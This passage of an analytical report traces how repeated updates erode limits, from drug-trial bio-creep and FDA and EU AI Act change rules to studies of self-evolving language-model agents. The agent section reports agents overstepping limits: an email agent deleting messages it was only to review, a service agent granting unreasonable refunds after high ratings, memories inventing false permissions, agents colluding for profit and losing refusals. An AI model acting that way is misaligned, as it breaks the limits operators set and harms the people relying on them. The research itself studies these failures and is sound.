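Careful margins don't prevent this if each new drug is compared with the last one approved. Regulators advise researchers to choose a margin that preserves part of the standard drug's effect, typically at least half, according to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*. Suppose the original drug's cure rate is 40 percentage points higher than a placebo's. If each new drug keeps exactly half of its predecessor's effect and then becomes the standard, the advantage over placebo falls to 20 points, then 10, 5 and 2.5. That is the worst case, but the study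 concluded from registered and published trials that the choice of margin does not protect against a loss of effect on average.

*A victim of its own progress* raises the same concern about migraine prevention, where several approved drugs have similar but not identical effects. If one trial compares drug B only with drug A, and the next compares drug C only with drug B, neither trial shows that the drugs still beat a placebo. The paper suggests basing the margin at least partly on the reference drug's own placebo-controlled trials, which don't change when a new drug arrives.

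A non-inferiority trial also needs a standard that is well supported by evidence. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* warns that comparing two experimental therapies, neither with much evidence behind it, usually teaches researchers little. Similarly, last week's version of the refund agent is a poor standard because the shop has only a week's experience with it.

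Some kinds of sloppy testing make a bad treatment more likely to pass. If patients in one group end up taking the other group's drug, the two groups' results look more alike, which makes it harder to prove a new drug superior but easier to declare it non-inferior. When 10 per cent of patients switch, the chance of wrongly declaring a drug non-inferior can rise from 2.5 per cent to between 8 and 10 per cent, according to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*. The shop would have a similar problem if customers pressed for more than 50 dollars in only a tenth of its test conversations. Compliance in those conversations could fall by 4 points while the overall figure fell by only 0.4, which is within the allowance.

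### An acceptability test for software

The FDA's 2019 discussion paper proposed that manufacturers of medical software could agree a protocol with the agency in advance and then make changes under it without further review. It did not specify rules for deciding which changes to accept. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), three biostatisticians at the University of Washington, tried to supply such rules in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They assumed that a manufacturer might propose any change, including harmful ones. This assumption has some basis, since drug companies have sometimes altered products to extend a patent or to make comparison harder for competitors. Software also allows far more changes than drug development, because a company can produce an update in days.

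Their test compares two versions on one or more *endpoints*, which are measures of performance. For diagnostic software these might be *sensitivity*, the share of ill patients it detects, and *specificity*, the share of healthy patients it clears. Let *m*ₖ(*f*) be the performance of version *f* on endpoint *k*, and εₖ the margin for that endpoint. An update from *f* to *f′* is acceptable if

*m*ₖ(*f′*) ≥ *m*ₖ(*f*) − εₖ for every endpoint, and *m*ₖ(*f′*) > *m*ₖ(*f*) for at least one.

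No endpoint may get worse by more than its margin, and at least one must improve. The margin lets a manufacturer trade a little specificity for a large gain in sensitivity, which doctors may well want.

Requiring each update to improve at least one endpoint does not prevent bio-creep. One of the study's examples is ContaCT, software that checks brain scans for a blocked large vessel and alerts a specialist. It reached 87 per cent sensitivity and 89 per cent specificity. Suppose software with those starting values goes through a pattern of updates that Feng and colleagues simulated. The margin is 0.05 on both endpoints. Each update lowers one endpoint by 0.025 and raises the other by 0.0125, alternating which one falls.

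| Updates so far | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.870 | 0.890 |
| 1 | 0.845 | 0.9025 |
| 2 | 0.8575 | 0.8775 |
| 10 | 0.8075 | 0.8275 |
| 20 | 0.745 | 0.765 |

Every pair of updates lowers each endpoint by 0.0125, so 20 updates lower it by 0.125. Among 1,000 patients with a blocked vessel, the software would now miss 255 instead of 130, even though every update passed and none used more than half its margin.

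After two updates, the software is worse than the original on both endpoints, so it would fail a direct comparison. Version 2 can be an acceptable replacement for version 1, and version 1 for the original, even when version 2 is not an acceptable replacement for the original. A smaller margin only slows the decline. With a margin of 0.01 and losses and gains scaled down to match, the same fall takes 100 updates, or about two years of weekly retraining.

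With a margin of zero, endpoints that the operator measures perfectly can't creep downwards, but the operator has to reject every trade-off. The Two-Gate rule avoids creep in a similar way, by requiring a real reduction in error from each update. Neither approach protects untested endpoints.

### Many tests, each with a small chance of error

The software in the table declined even though the tests made no mistakes. Real tests use a limited number of cases and sometimes pass an update that they should have rejected. Suppose this happens with 1 per cent of unacceptable updates. If a manufacturer proposes 100 unacceptable updates, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

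1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

At an error rate of 5 per cent, a common choice in statistics, at least one wrong approval becomes more likely than not after 14 unacceptable updates. The 63 per cent chance applies only if all 100 updates are unacceptable. If only 10 are, the chance is about 10 per cent. The operator usually doesn't know how many are unacceptable.

The simplest correction divides the total risk among the tests. To keep the chance of any wrong approval in 100 updates below 5 per cent, the operator can run each test at an error rate of 0.05 per cent. Under the usual approximations, a test that strict needs only about 2.8 times as many cases as a test at 5 per cent to have the same 80 per cent chance of approving a given good update. But the operator has to know the number of updates beforehand, which is impossible for an adaptive system with no planned end.

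Chance errors and bio-creep need separate remedies. Stricter tests would not have protected the software in the table, because every approval was correct under the rule in use. An operator who always compares updates with the original version avoids that kind of creep, but will still approve a bad update by chance given enough attempts. The two problems combine when each update is compared with the latest version, because a bad update that passes by chance lowers the standard for all later ones.

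### Which earlier version should an update have to match?

Feng and colleagues compared several approval policies. "Blind", the simplest, approves every update, and "Fixed" approves none. "Reset" tests each proposed update against the latest approved version, and "Baseline" tests it against the original version, both at an error rate of 5 per cent.

Baseline prevents steady decline below the original, but it doesn't protect later improvements. Suppose software starts with a sensitivity of 0.70 and improves to 0.80 over two years. Under Baseline with a margin of 0.05, the next update could lower sensitivity to 0.65 if it gained a little specificity over the original. The manufacturer might argue that 0.65 was nearly good enough to begin with, but doctors who had come to rely on 0.80 would disagree.

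The BAC policy, named for the "bad approval count" it controls, requires a new version to be an acceptable replacement for *every* version approved so far. If the tests make no errors, no endpoint can then fall more than one margin below the best level any approved version has reached on it. In the pattern from the table, the first update would pass and the second would fail, because it is worse than the original on both endpoints.

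In BAC, a proposal goes through these steps:

1. The software collects results from new patients. Using fresh cases means that a developer can't tailor a proposal to the cases that will judge it.
2. The policy compares the proposal with the oldest approved version, then the next oldest, and so on. It stops at the first comparison that the proposal fails.
3. If the evidence isn't yet sufficient, the policy can look again as more patients arrive, up to a maximum waiting time. It divides the permitted error among these looks, since repeated looking would otherwise raise the chance of a lucky pass.
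4. The proposal goes into use only if it passes every comparison.

The many comparisons in step 2 don't increase the chance of approving a bad proposal. To be approved, a bad proposal has to pass the test against the first version it isn't an acceptable replacement for, and the chance of that is no higher than that one test's error rate.

BAC also has an *error budget*. In the simulations it allowed an expected 0.2 bad approvals in any window of 15 time steps. Each proposal uses part of the budget until it leaves the window. If the operator divides the budget evenly, each proposal gets an error rate of roughly 1.3 per cent. The budget limits the rate of bad approvals but not their lifetime total. With one proposal a week, it allows about 0.7 bad approvals a year. The damage doesn't build up as it does under Reset, because the next proposal still has to match the original and every other approved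 version, including those from before the mistake. But the bad version stays in service until another proposal passes.

A window that never ended would limit the lifetime total, but each approved update would permanently use up part of the budget, so soon almost no further updates could be approved.

A related policy, BABR, rewards real progress by giving back some of the budget when a version proves better than the last "benchmark" on the tested endpoints, with no margin. Feng and colleagues chose benchmarks because a manufacturer could easily inflate a count of ordinary approvals. For example, one version might have a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.78, and another the reverse. Each is an acceptable replacement for the other, so a manufacturer could switch between them forever and appear to make steady progress.

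These policies place a practical burden on the operator. BAC tests on new patients, so the operator has to keep every approved version working and run it on the new cases. That may be easy for a small diagnostic model, but it would be much harder for the refund agent if the supplier of its underlying language model withdrew old versions.

### How the policies did in simulations

Feng and colleagues ran each simulation 50 times, with a margin of 0.05 for both sensitivity and specificity. The table gives sensitivity, and specificity was almost the same except in the simulation with accumulating data. The columns for deterioration and for rise and fall give the value at the end of the run. The last two columns give the average over the run, which reflects how long patients waited for improvements.

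| Policy | Steady deterioration (end) | Rise, then fall and rise (end) | Retraining on accumulating data (average) | Large improvements (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.788 | 0.697 | 0.574 | 0.682 |
| Blind | not reported | 0.711 | 0.922 | 0.790 |
| Reset | 0.715 | 0.801 | 0.840 | 0.771 |
| Baseline | 0.779 | 0.749 | 0.845 | 0.779 |
| BAC | 0.778 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.753 |
| BABR | 0.777 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.757 |

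In the first simulation, the manufacturer proposed updates in the alternating pattern for 200 time steps. A well-meaning company might do something similar while making its software cheaper or simpler. Reset approved about nine updates on average, and both endpoints fell by about 0.07, more than the margin for a single update. BAC and BABR approved about one update, as expected from the arithmetic, and the endpoints fell by about 0.01.

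Baseline also held up well in that simulation but did badly when proposals improved for 15 steps and then alternately declined and improved. It approved about 42 updates and finished 0.05 below BAC, because many versions worse than the current one were still acceptable compared with the original. Reset did slightly better than BAC here, so comparing with the latest version isn't always a mistake. Reset failed only when the manufacturer kept proposing slightly worse versions. An operator seldom knows beforehand what kind of proposals will come, which favors BAC because it avoided a serious decline in both simulations.

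BAC slows improvement. In a simulation where a manufacturer retrained the same kind of model on more and more data, average sensitivity was 0.825 under BAC, 0.840 under Reset and 0.922 under Blind, which has no tests. Out of 1,000 ill patients, BAC would on average have missed 15 more than Reset and 97 more than Blind. Blind did so well because nearly every proposed update was an improvement, and it would be reckless to count on that. By the end of the run, every policy that allowed updates had reached about 0.95, so most of the difference in average sensitivity came from delay.

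Delay was also the main drawback when each proposal was a large improvement. Feng and colleagues write that the final versions under BABR and Reset differed by 4 per cent on average, but their table gives 0.802 for both. The averages over the run differ, at 0.757 and 0.771. They conclude that error control does not substantially reduce the approval of good updates. On these figures, that seems fair in a comparison with Reset, but it is harder to accept in a comparison with Blind when the software is new and improving quickly.

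BAC may also be stricter than necessary. Its budget allowed 0.2 bad approvals per window, but the highest rate in any simulation where the policy's assumptions held was 0.02. A less cautious way of adding up the risks might approve good updates sooner without exceeding the budget.

### When the population changes

The guarantees for BAC and BABR assume that neither the mix of patients nor the relation between symptoms and illness changes. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) calls this a basic limit of the earlier method, which controls errors only if the data are independent and come from one distribution throughout.

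Feng and colleagues found that BAC still controlled its errors when performance rose and fell over time, as long as the versions kept the same ranking, so that an update unacceptable in spring was also unacceptable in autumn. For such cases they suggest tests that combine separate results from each period. BAC failed when the ranking kept changing. In that simulation, each proposed update was worse than the current version on average but better at certain times, and BAC approved some of them at those times. By the end, sensitivity was 0.633 under BAC and 0.773 for the original version without updates. Averaged over the whole run, the difference was smaller, 0.687 against 0.712.

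The shop could make the same mistake by testing a new version in December. Gift buyers might rarely press for large refunds, so a generous agent would look as safe as a strict one, and the difference would appear in January. Waiting a full year before each approval would account for seasonal changes, but the shop retrains its agent every week.

Comparing versions has another weakness when the population changes, even if the versions keep the same ranking. In one of the simulations, the original version's sensitivity was 0.652 at the end of the run, well below its average of 0.712, although nobody had altered it. Any new version that matched it would have passed. The rule "no worse than the original" therefore doesn't ensure that a limit holds, because the original may no longer meet it. For the refund limit, the shop also needs a floor, such as *p*ₜ ≥ 0.995, and must keep checking that its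 test conversations resemble the ones customers now have.

Feng and colleagues doubt that a fully automatic policy can both control errors indefinitely and approve good updates quickly. They suggest that human experts do a thorough review every couple of years, with an automatic policy in between. A review could catch a slow decline if the experts compared the current version with the original, but reviewing only the latest update would have the same flaw as Reset and cost more.

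### The FDA's change control plans

Once the FDA has authorised a device's predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer may make the changes in it without a new application for each one. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, report that the agency issued the present guidance in August 2025. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends three parts:

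- **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists the specific changes it plans and the performance it expects from them.
- **Modification protocol.** It sets out how it will develop, test and introduce each change, including the criteria a change has to meet.
- **Impact assessment.** It weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol keeps the risks under control.

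In a webinar on the December 2024 version of the guidance, which had the same three parts, FDA officials said the impact assessment should compare the device after each individual change with the device before any change, which gives the plan a fixed reference. They said the assessment should also discuss how the changes affect one another and what they do together.

But the manufacturer writes this assessment before making the changes, so it can only predict their effect. The criteria in the protocol determine whether each retrained version has to match the original. The officials' example suggests that the FDA would like it to. In it, a manufacturer retrains an imaging system that highlights possible cancers, to make it faster. The plan allows this if sensitivity and specificity stay above a level set in advance. The new version is 20 per cent faster and statistically equivalent to the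 *baseline* system, so the company needs no new application. It would need one to use the system with a different dose of the imaging drug, which the plan didn't cover.

A plan like that resembles the Baseline policy and has the same gap. Suppose the required sensitivity is 0.85 and the device's sensitivity rises from 0.87 to 0.93. A later update for speed could lower it to 0.86 and still comply with the plan.

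The "cumulative impact" in the assessment covers only the combined effect of the different changes in the plan, whereas bio-creep can come from a single kind of change, such as retraining on new data, that the manufacturer makes repeatedly. The FDA officials advised companies to plan only a limited number of specific changes, but this doesn't limit how often a company makes each one. They said the protocol should include a statistical analysis plan, performance targets and test data that the company keeps separate. They did not list an error budget, though a careful manufacturer could write one into the statistical plan.

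The FDA has guarded against one way the reference could move. Many devices reach the US market because the manufacturer shows that they are substantially equivalent to an earlier device, the *predicate*. If the predicate has a change control plan, the new device must be compared with the version from before any changes under the plan. Without that rule, if one company's product got worse, the worse version could become the standard for another company's product. The reference can still move in larger steps, because a newly cleared device can serve as the predicate for the next, much as drug B became the comparison for drug C. A new authorisation also gives the manufacturer a new starting version.

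### Continued learning under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act compares changes to a high-risk system with its initial *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on the market. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants and many medical devices. A *substantial modification* is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43, a substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment, even if its current user just keeps using it.

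Systems that keep learning get an exception. European Commission's *Recital 128* explains that changes to such a system's algorithm and performance are not a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and had them assessed at the start. The provider therefore describes an envelope of permitted change, and learning may continue inside it. In their analysis, CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), the Centre on Regulation in Europe adds that changes have to stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. (Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the members that gave support or input to the series.)

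On this reading, the Act requires a fixed reference, and in one respect a firmer one than Reset or Baseline. The test is whether the system is still inside its original envelope, so a provider can't excuse a large total change by pointing out that each weekly step was small. But much depends on how broad the provider makes the envelope, which CERRE describes as a strategic choice because a broad initial assessment can accommodate more later changes. If a company declared that sensitivity might vary between 0.75 and 0.95, the software in the earlier table could go through 16 of its 20 updates before leaving that range. None of these provisions sets an error budget or limits the number of updates, and a provider that tests every version against its envelope will eventually pass a bad one by chance.

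The reference also moves after a substantial modification, because the Act then treats the system as a new one. This is less dangerous than moving the reference in a non-inferiority trial, because the assessor checks the new system against the Act's requirements, not against its predecessor. If those requirements translate into a definite number, such as a minimum accuracy for every group of applicants, the system can't gradually fall below it through repeated assessments. Otherwise, the assessor has to judge each time what is adequate, and may well be influenced by what the last version achieved.

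CERRE illustrates the uncertain boundary with a retailer that uses AI to rank job applicants. The retailer periodically retrains the system on the latest twelve months of applications, and performance may shift slightly between demographic groups. This could be routine maintenance or a substantial modification, and the Commission was still preparing guidelines on the question in June 2026. CERRE suggests that the guidelines might include numerical thresholds where feasible. Such a threshold would help with repeated retraining only if providers measured the shift from the initial assessment. A threshold of one percentage point per retraining would let small shifts add up, which was the shop's mistake with its allowance of 0.005.

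An update can also break a limit in a system that nobody has changed. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses four AI systems from different suppliers. The first estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and that estimate determines how closely an alarm system on the ward monitors the patient afterwards. The supplier of the first system recalibrates it on more recent patients, which improves its accuracy for elderly people and stays within its change control plan. But a "high-risk" score now means something slightly different, so the alarm system may be working outside the range in which its supplier tested it. BAC wouldn't catch this if it compared only versions of the risk estimator. The hospital would have to test the systems together, and CERRE asks who should be responsible when the risk comes from their interaction.

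Most of this has yet to take effect. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone the requirements for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems already in use on those dates are mostly exempt unless their design later undergoes "significant changes", although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The amended text does not specify whether many small changes can add up to a significant one. A recruitment company that puts its system into service in November 2027 and retrains it every week could therefore argue for years that it has never made a change large enough to end the exemption.

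## What has been observed in language-model agents that learn from their own experience?

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) describe their experiments as the first systematic study of how AI agents go wrong while improving themselves. An agent can change through its model's weights, its memory, its tools or its *workflow*, the arrangement of steps and model calls it uses for a task. The researchers tested each route separately, in most cases by letting an agent learn from ordinary work and then checking how safely it behaved.

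### Retraining on problems the model invents

In the Absolute-Zero training method, a single model alternates between inventing coding problems and solving them. It earns reward for inventing problems it can learn from and for solving them correctly, and software checks the solutions by running the code. Shao and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models that other researchers had trained this way with the originals on standard lists of harmful requests. Each trained model was less safe than its original, although the training problems contained nothing openly harmful.

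They also ran the training themselves for 200 steps on two of the smaller models, testing each model every 10 steps on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests. The share of safe answers declined gradually over the whole run. Of all their tests, this one comes closest to measuring *p*ₜ, because the questions stayed the same while the model changed. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe answers from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, a gain of 13 safe answers out of 400, but the share was still below its original level.

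SEAgent, which operates a computer through its screen, trains on tasks that get harder as it improves. It refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing pages before this training, but carried out such instructions and clicked on the pages afterwards.

These tests had no control group, such as a copy of each model trained for just as long on neutral material, so they can't show whether self-improvement caused the decline. Some of the Qwen2.5 models were also "base" versions, released without the usual training to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, so they started with less of a built-in limit.

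### Lessons stored in memory

SE-Agent, a coding agent, reviews its past attempts and writes down strategies for later tasks. Shao and colleagues ran it on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large coding model, and gave it three rounds of practice on 50 real software problems. They then sent it 160 requests for malicious code, with and without the stored strategies in its prompt. It refused 159 of the requests (99.4 per cent) without the strategies and 87 (54.4 per cent) with them.

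The agent produced successful malicious code for 33 requests, up from one. Another 40 answers were neither refusals nor successes, for instance because the code was incomplete. When the researchers added an instruction to treat the memories as reference only and decide independently, refusals rose to 66.9 per cent, recovering 20 of the 72 that had been lost.

Another test is closer to the shop's refund agent. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each, a model saw six past interactions, three successful and three unsuccessful, and then received a new request. Without these records, none of the seven models tested gave an unsafe response. With them, the models gave unsafe responses in 71.8 per cent of cases on average, or 51.4 per cent with the "reference only" instruction. In one medical case, a patient had been shot, and Gemini 2.5 Pro offered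 reassurance and suggested deep breathing because similar replies had gone well before.

The researchers wrote these records themselves, so the result shows how models use a misleading record, not how often they would build one. They therefore also simulated a customer-service agent that built its own memory over 100 conversations, and gave it ten test requests every ten conversations. Its behaviour was stable until conversation 60, then suddenly got much worse. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund request shortly before and received a high rating, and from then on it linked refunds with high ratings.

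This is the risk for the shop, but the evidence is weak. The test used ten requests, so one different answer would change the result by ten percentage points. The agent also had no refund limit to break, since its instructions were to put customer satisfaction first while balancing customers' needs with company policy. The scoring instructions printed in the paper seem to belong to a different scenario, in which a salesperson gets high marks only for lying about a drone, so readers can't check what the simulated customers rewarded.

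If the sudden change is typical, the timing of tests matters more when an agent learns through memory than when it is retrained. A monthly test might catch a slow decline caused by retraining early enough, but one bad note saved to memory can change an agent's behaviour the same day.

### Tools and workflows

Shao and colleagues tested how agents reuse their own tools by giving them 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless, such as unpacking an archive, and the agent could write and save a small program for it. The second was similar but risky. For example, the new archive might contain a file designed to overwrite part of the system. Across eight models, the agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5 per cent of cases on average, either because the saved program was faulty or because the agent used a sound program carelessly.

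That figure doesn't measure erosion, because there are no results from agents without a stored program to compare it with. It may only reflect how often these models write insecure code. A test in which agents had to decide whether to adopt software from the internet with malicious code hidden in it has the same limitation. The best model rejected 7.28 per cent of the 371 samples, and 69.0 per cent when explicitly instructed to check for danger. The rise suggests that it could recognise many of the problems but hadn't looked for them, although an agent that had merely become suspicious of all software would have shown the same rise.

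In the workflow test, an automatic search ran for 20 rounds to find a better way to arrange an agent's steps on coding problems. The resulting workflow generated three answers and chose one. The agent refused 36.3 per cent of 160 requests for malicious code before the search and 5.6 per cent afterwards, although the underlying model was the same. Shao and colleagues found that the choosing step tended to select the more detailed answer, even when it was more harmful.

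Simple arithmetic may explain much of this. If the choosing step always prefers a program to a refusal, the agent refuses only when all three attempts are refusals. If the attempts were independent, that would happen with probability 0.363³, or about 4.8 per cent. Attempts at the same request are rarely independent, so the true effect is probably smaller. The shop could have the same problem. Suppose its agent drafts three replies, each of which keeps to the 50-dollar limit with probability 0.99, and software sends the one that customers will like best. If that is always the most generous draft, the chance of a breach rises from 1 to about 3 per cent without any change in the model.

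### What a fall in refusals can and can't show

The coding-memory test changed the agent's instructions as well as its memory. The original instructions were a single sentence describing the agent as a helpful coding assistant. The later version added an instruction to learn from earlier successes, followed by the stored strategies. Refusals may have fallen because of what the strategies contained, because the prompt was longer, or because it emphasized completing tasks. A comparison using equally long notes on an unrelated subject, introduced in the same way, would have helped to separate these causes.

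The wording around a memory can substantially affect a model's score. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *TAME*, scored models on a mixture of safety, privacy, fairness, truthfulness and robustness. On the science questions, GPT-5.2 scored 0.607 by itself and 0.813 inside ReasoningBank, a memory system that had not yet stored anything, so in this case the setup alone raised the score by about 20 points.

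Their main experiment avoids this problem by comparing each memory system with itself, first empty and then full. The agents worked through ordinary problems and learned only whether each answer was right. The researchers then froze the memory and ran the trustworthiness tests. These are the results for ReasoningBank:

| Model | Field | Score with empty memory | Score after all the problems |
|---|---|---|---|
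| Qwen3-32B | Science | 0.802 | 0.799 |
| Qwen3-32B | Maths | 0.550 | 0.507 |
| Qwen3-32B | Tool use | 0.775 | 0.762 |
| Qwen3-32B | Code | 0.462 | 0.395 |
| GPT-5.2 | Science | 0.813 | 0.798 |
| GPT-5.2 | Maths | 0.690 | 0.673 |
| GPT-5.2 | Tool use | 0.758 | 0.581 |
| GPT-5.2 | Code | 0.846 | 0.844 |

All eight scores fell, but most of the drops are small enough to be due to chance. Only GPT-5.2's drop of almost 18 points in tool use is large. With a different memory system, both models' science scores rose by more than 6 points. The results therefore don't support the claim that memory generally makes agents less trustworthy, and Cheng and colleagues describe the drift as dependent on the field.

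Their remedy attaches a note about possible risks to every stored lesson. Scores held up fairly well with the whole system in place, but the notes contributed little in science, the one field where the researchers tested them separately. Without the notes, GPT-5.2's score was 0.7 points lower after the first set of problems and no different after the second.

Refusal scores are also an uncertain guide to whether an agent will keep to operator limits. Developers train models to refuse to write malware for any customer, whereas an operator limit usually depends on local facts, such as how much one shop lets its agent refund. An agent with a 50-dollar refund limit could refuse to write a virus and still refund 200 dollars, or keep to the limit even after it became more willing to write viruses. The experiments show that an agent can lose a restriction its developer trained into it while it learns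 something else. This makes it more plausible that operator limits erode too, but the experiments didn't measure that.

Shao and colleagues used models released in 2024 and 2025, from Llama 3.1 to GPT-5, and later models may behave better or worse.

### Permissions that an agent remembers wrongly

In February 2026 an email agent deleted more than 200 messages that its owner had asked it only to review. She had told it to confirm with her before acting, but the agent lost that instruction when its software condensed a long conversation. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) cites this case and measures how often similar failures happen when nobody is attacking the agent. Its test, EAL-Bench, comes much closer to testing an operator limit than a list of harmful requests does.

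One model, the writer, reads an organisation's messages and keeps a memory of who may do what. Another model, the executor, receives only that memory and a request, and decides whether to act. A hidden program keeps an exact record of the permissions. In one case, a buyer may spend up to 6,000 dollars on lunches and coffee from a caterer, and a later message limits this permission to lunches. Then an accounting record, which has no authority to change permissions, lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". The writer adds refreshments to the permission in its memory, and the executor places a forbidden order.

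Cerruti and colleagues compared writers that read the whole history at once with writers that received it in 5 to 18 batches and had only their own earlier memory to build on. The table gives the share of forbidden requests that the executor carried out, averaged over purchasing, cybersecurity and finance.

| How the writer built the memory | Free text | Structured records |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 1.3% | 0.8% |
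| Batch by batch | 14.9% | 27.7% |

The messages and models were the same in each row, so repeated updating caused the difference. The executors still carried out at least 90 per cent of permitted requests on average, which rules out a general collapse in performance. Structured records did worse than free text when the writer worked in batches, and in finance the executor carried out 45.9 per cent of forbidden requests.

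The researchers then took 390 trials in which the memory wrongly permitted a request and replaced the memory with a correct one. Forbidden actions fell from 386 to one. The executor had been following the permissions it was shown, so the shop couldn't fix this kind of fault by making its agent more obedient.

Many of the false permissions came from people or records repeating an old permission that was no longer valid. In histories without such repetition, the memory wrongly permitted 0.5 per cent of forbidden requests, compared with 17.5 per cent when an old permission came up twice. The figure was 13.4 per cent with four repetitions, so it didn't rise steadily with repetition. Other errors arose when a writer tried to record the end of a permission but the software rejected the entry as badly formed, leaving the old permission in place. Writers introduced an error at 10.0 per cent of updates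 and repaired one at 3.9 per cent, though most errors didn't add a permission.

EAL-Bench also includes the neutral control that the earlier memory tests lack. For three rounds, Cerruti and colleagues fed a log of the executor's decisions back to the writer, while a copy of the writer received the same number of empty updates. The writers with the log created 171 permission records that rested only on the agent's own actions, compared with 4 from the copies, but forbidden actions rose by less than 3 points. The executors also carried out 14.3 points fewer permitted requests than in the control, so an agent that learns from its own record can become too strict as well as too lax.

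Rebuilding the memory from the full history after every third batch reduced forbidden actions from 27.7 to 4.3 per cent on average, but the writer had to read up to three times as much text. In a small purchasing test, the rate was 2.5 per cent when the last rebuild came after the misleading messages, and 48.1 per cent when two more updates followed that rebuild. An instruction to record only permissions from authorised people reduced forbidden actions in purchasing and finance. In cybersecurity it raised them from 10.5 to 20.4 per cent, because the writers then produced more entries that the software rejected.

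Six of the seven writers were 2026 models. Averaged over all four ways of building the memory, their rates of forbidden actions were 6.6 to 11.3 per cent, against 23.0 per cent for the one 2025 model. Newer models may do better, but a single older model is weak evidence of a trend. Every writer created false permissions in every field.

EAL-Bench uses invented cases in which permissions change for legitimate reasons, so it doesn't follow one fixed limit through a long series of updates. Developers reported in 2026 that some of their models did not reliably stay within their authorised scope, but that alone is not evidence of erosion, because a version that oversteps may be no worse than the one before it. To show erosion, a developer would have to give both versions the same test.

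### When reward pushes an agent back towards the rule

In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) studied trained habits and assigned roles instead of stated limits. They used small Qwen3 models and models from the GPT-4.1 family. In one experiment, agents could solve maths problems directly, losing 0.2 points, or with a programming tool, losing 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The researchers trained some agents to use the tool, let them build up a history of easy problems, and then tested them on hard ones.

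After five easy problems, one trained model's tool use on hard problems fell from 57.3 to 17.2 per cent, and its accuracy fell from 59.2 to 45.2 per cent. The untrained version's tool use fell less, from 45.2 to 24.8 per cent, and it ended up more accurate than the trained model.

The agent probably lost reward by using the tool less, so the change doesn't seem to be the shift to self-interested behaviour that Han and colleagues describe. Using the tool deducts an extra 0.5 points and a correct hard answer earns 5, so using it raises the expected score whenever it improves the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points. If the drop in tool use caused the whole loss of accuracy, the tool had been raising accuracy on those problems by about 35 percentage points. The agent had learned on easy problems that it didn't need the tool, and it applied that lesson to hard problems, where it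 did. The experiment doesn't include an equally long history of neutral text, so the longer prompt may also have contributed.

In another experiment, eight agents chose in each of three rounds whether to collude, which was profitable only if enough of them did. When four were enough, 76.8 per cent of untrained agents colluded at the start, compared with 35.7 per cent of agents trained by one method to avoid it. When two or four were enough, collusion became more common from round to round, even among trained agents. When six or eight were needed, early attempts failed and collusion declined, often almost to zero. Experience therefore made the trained agents more likely to collude when collusion was profitable and less likely when it lost money, much as an agent would behave if it treated a penalty as a price.

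A third experiment had agents bargain over a number for six rounds, some assigned to push it up and others to push it down. Untrained agents increasingly abandoned their roles, but agents trained to keep their roles continued to do so fairly reliably. This result is hard to reconcile with the paper's general claim that the benefits of such training erode quickly.

### Three explanations, and how to tell them apart

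Researchers use "forgetting" and "misalignment" for several of these changes. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, a survey by Gong, Bi and colleagues (September 2026), distinguishes losing a skill from losing a safety property. An agent that gets worse at French after months of coding has forgotten something but hasn't broken any limit. If it stops asking before it deletes files, it has lost a safety property, even if its coding has improved. A general decline in test scores can't show that a safety property has been lost, so researchers have to test the property itself.

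The survey lists six ways in which risk can build up, several of which may occur together:

- An agent's priorities drift away from what its operator intended.
- Later updates build on earlier mistakes and enlarge them.
- False, biased or hostile information enters the experience that the agent keeps.
- A safety property that used to be reliable weakens, even as the agent gets better at its tasks.
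- The evaluation that selects updates changes, or was biased from the start.
- Unsafe tendencies pass to later versions, or to other systems that use the agent's data and tools.

The fourth is closest to erosion as defined here, and the others are mostly possible causes of it. Gong and colleagues treat it as an open question whether protections survive long sequences of different updates.

The declines in these experiments have at least three possible explanations, and each calls for a different remedy. One is general forgetting, in which any sufficiently large change weakens older behaviour, whatever the new material contains. If that is the cause, the shop should keep retraining its agent on the refund limit. General forgetting fits the gradual decline under Absolute-Zero, but it fits EAL-Bench badly, because updates without content produced hardly any false permissions and the executors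 behaved correctly as soon as their memory was right.

Selection for task success means the agent keeps whatever scored well, including breaches. Under the usual rule for storing memories, as Cheng and colleagues formulate it, an agent keeps any strategy whose task score is above a threshold, whether or not the strategy is trustworthy. If selection is the cause, the shop would have to stop rewarding breaches. The collusion experiment supports this explanation, as does the service agent's sudden change after a well-rated refund. But selection can't explain the false permissions in EAL-Bench, because the writers weren't rewarded for them.

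An agent can also store a lesson without the conditions that made it right. It may record "refunded 200 dollars, customer satisfied" and leave out that a manager had approved the payment. Gong and colleagues point out that this can happen without an attacker, when an agent summarises a successful strategy. The shop would therefore need to store each lesson with its source and conditions. This account fits the maths agents that gave up their tool. It also fits, more loosely, a writer that records a permission without noticing that the person repeating it had no authority to grant it.

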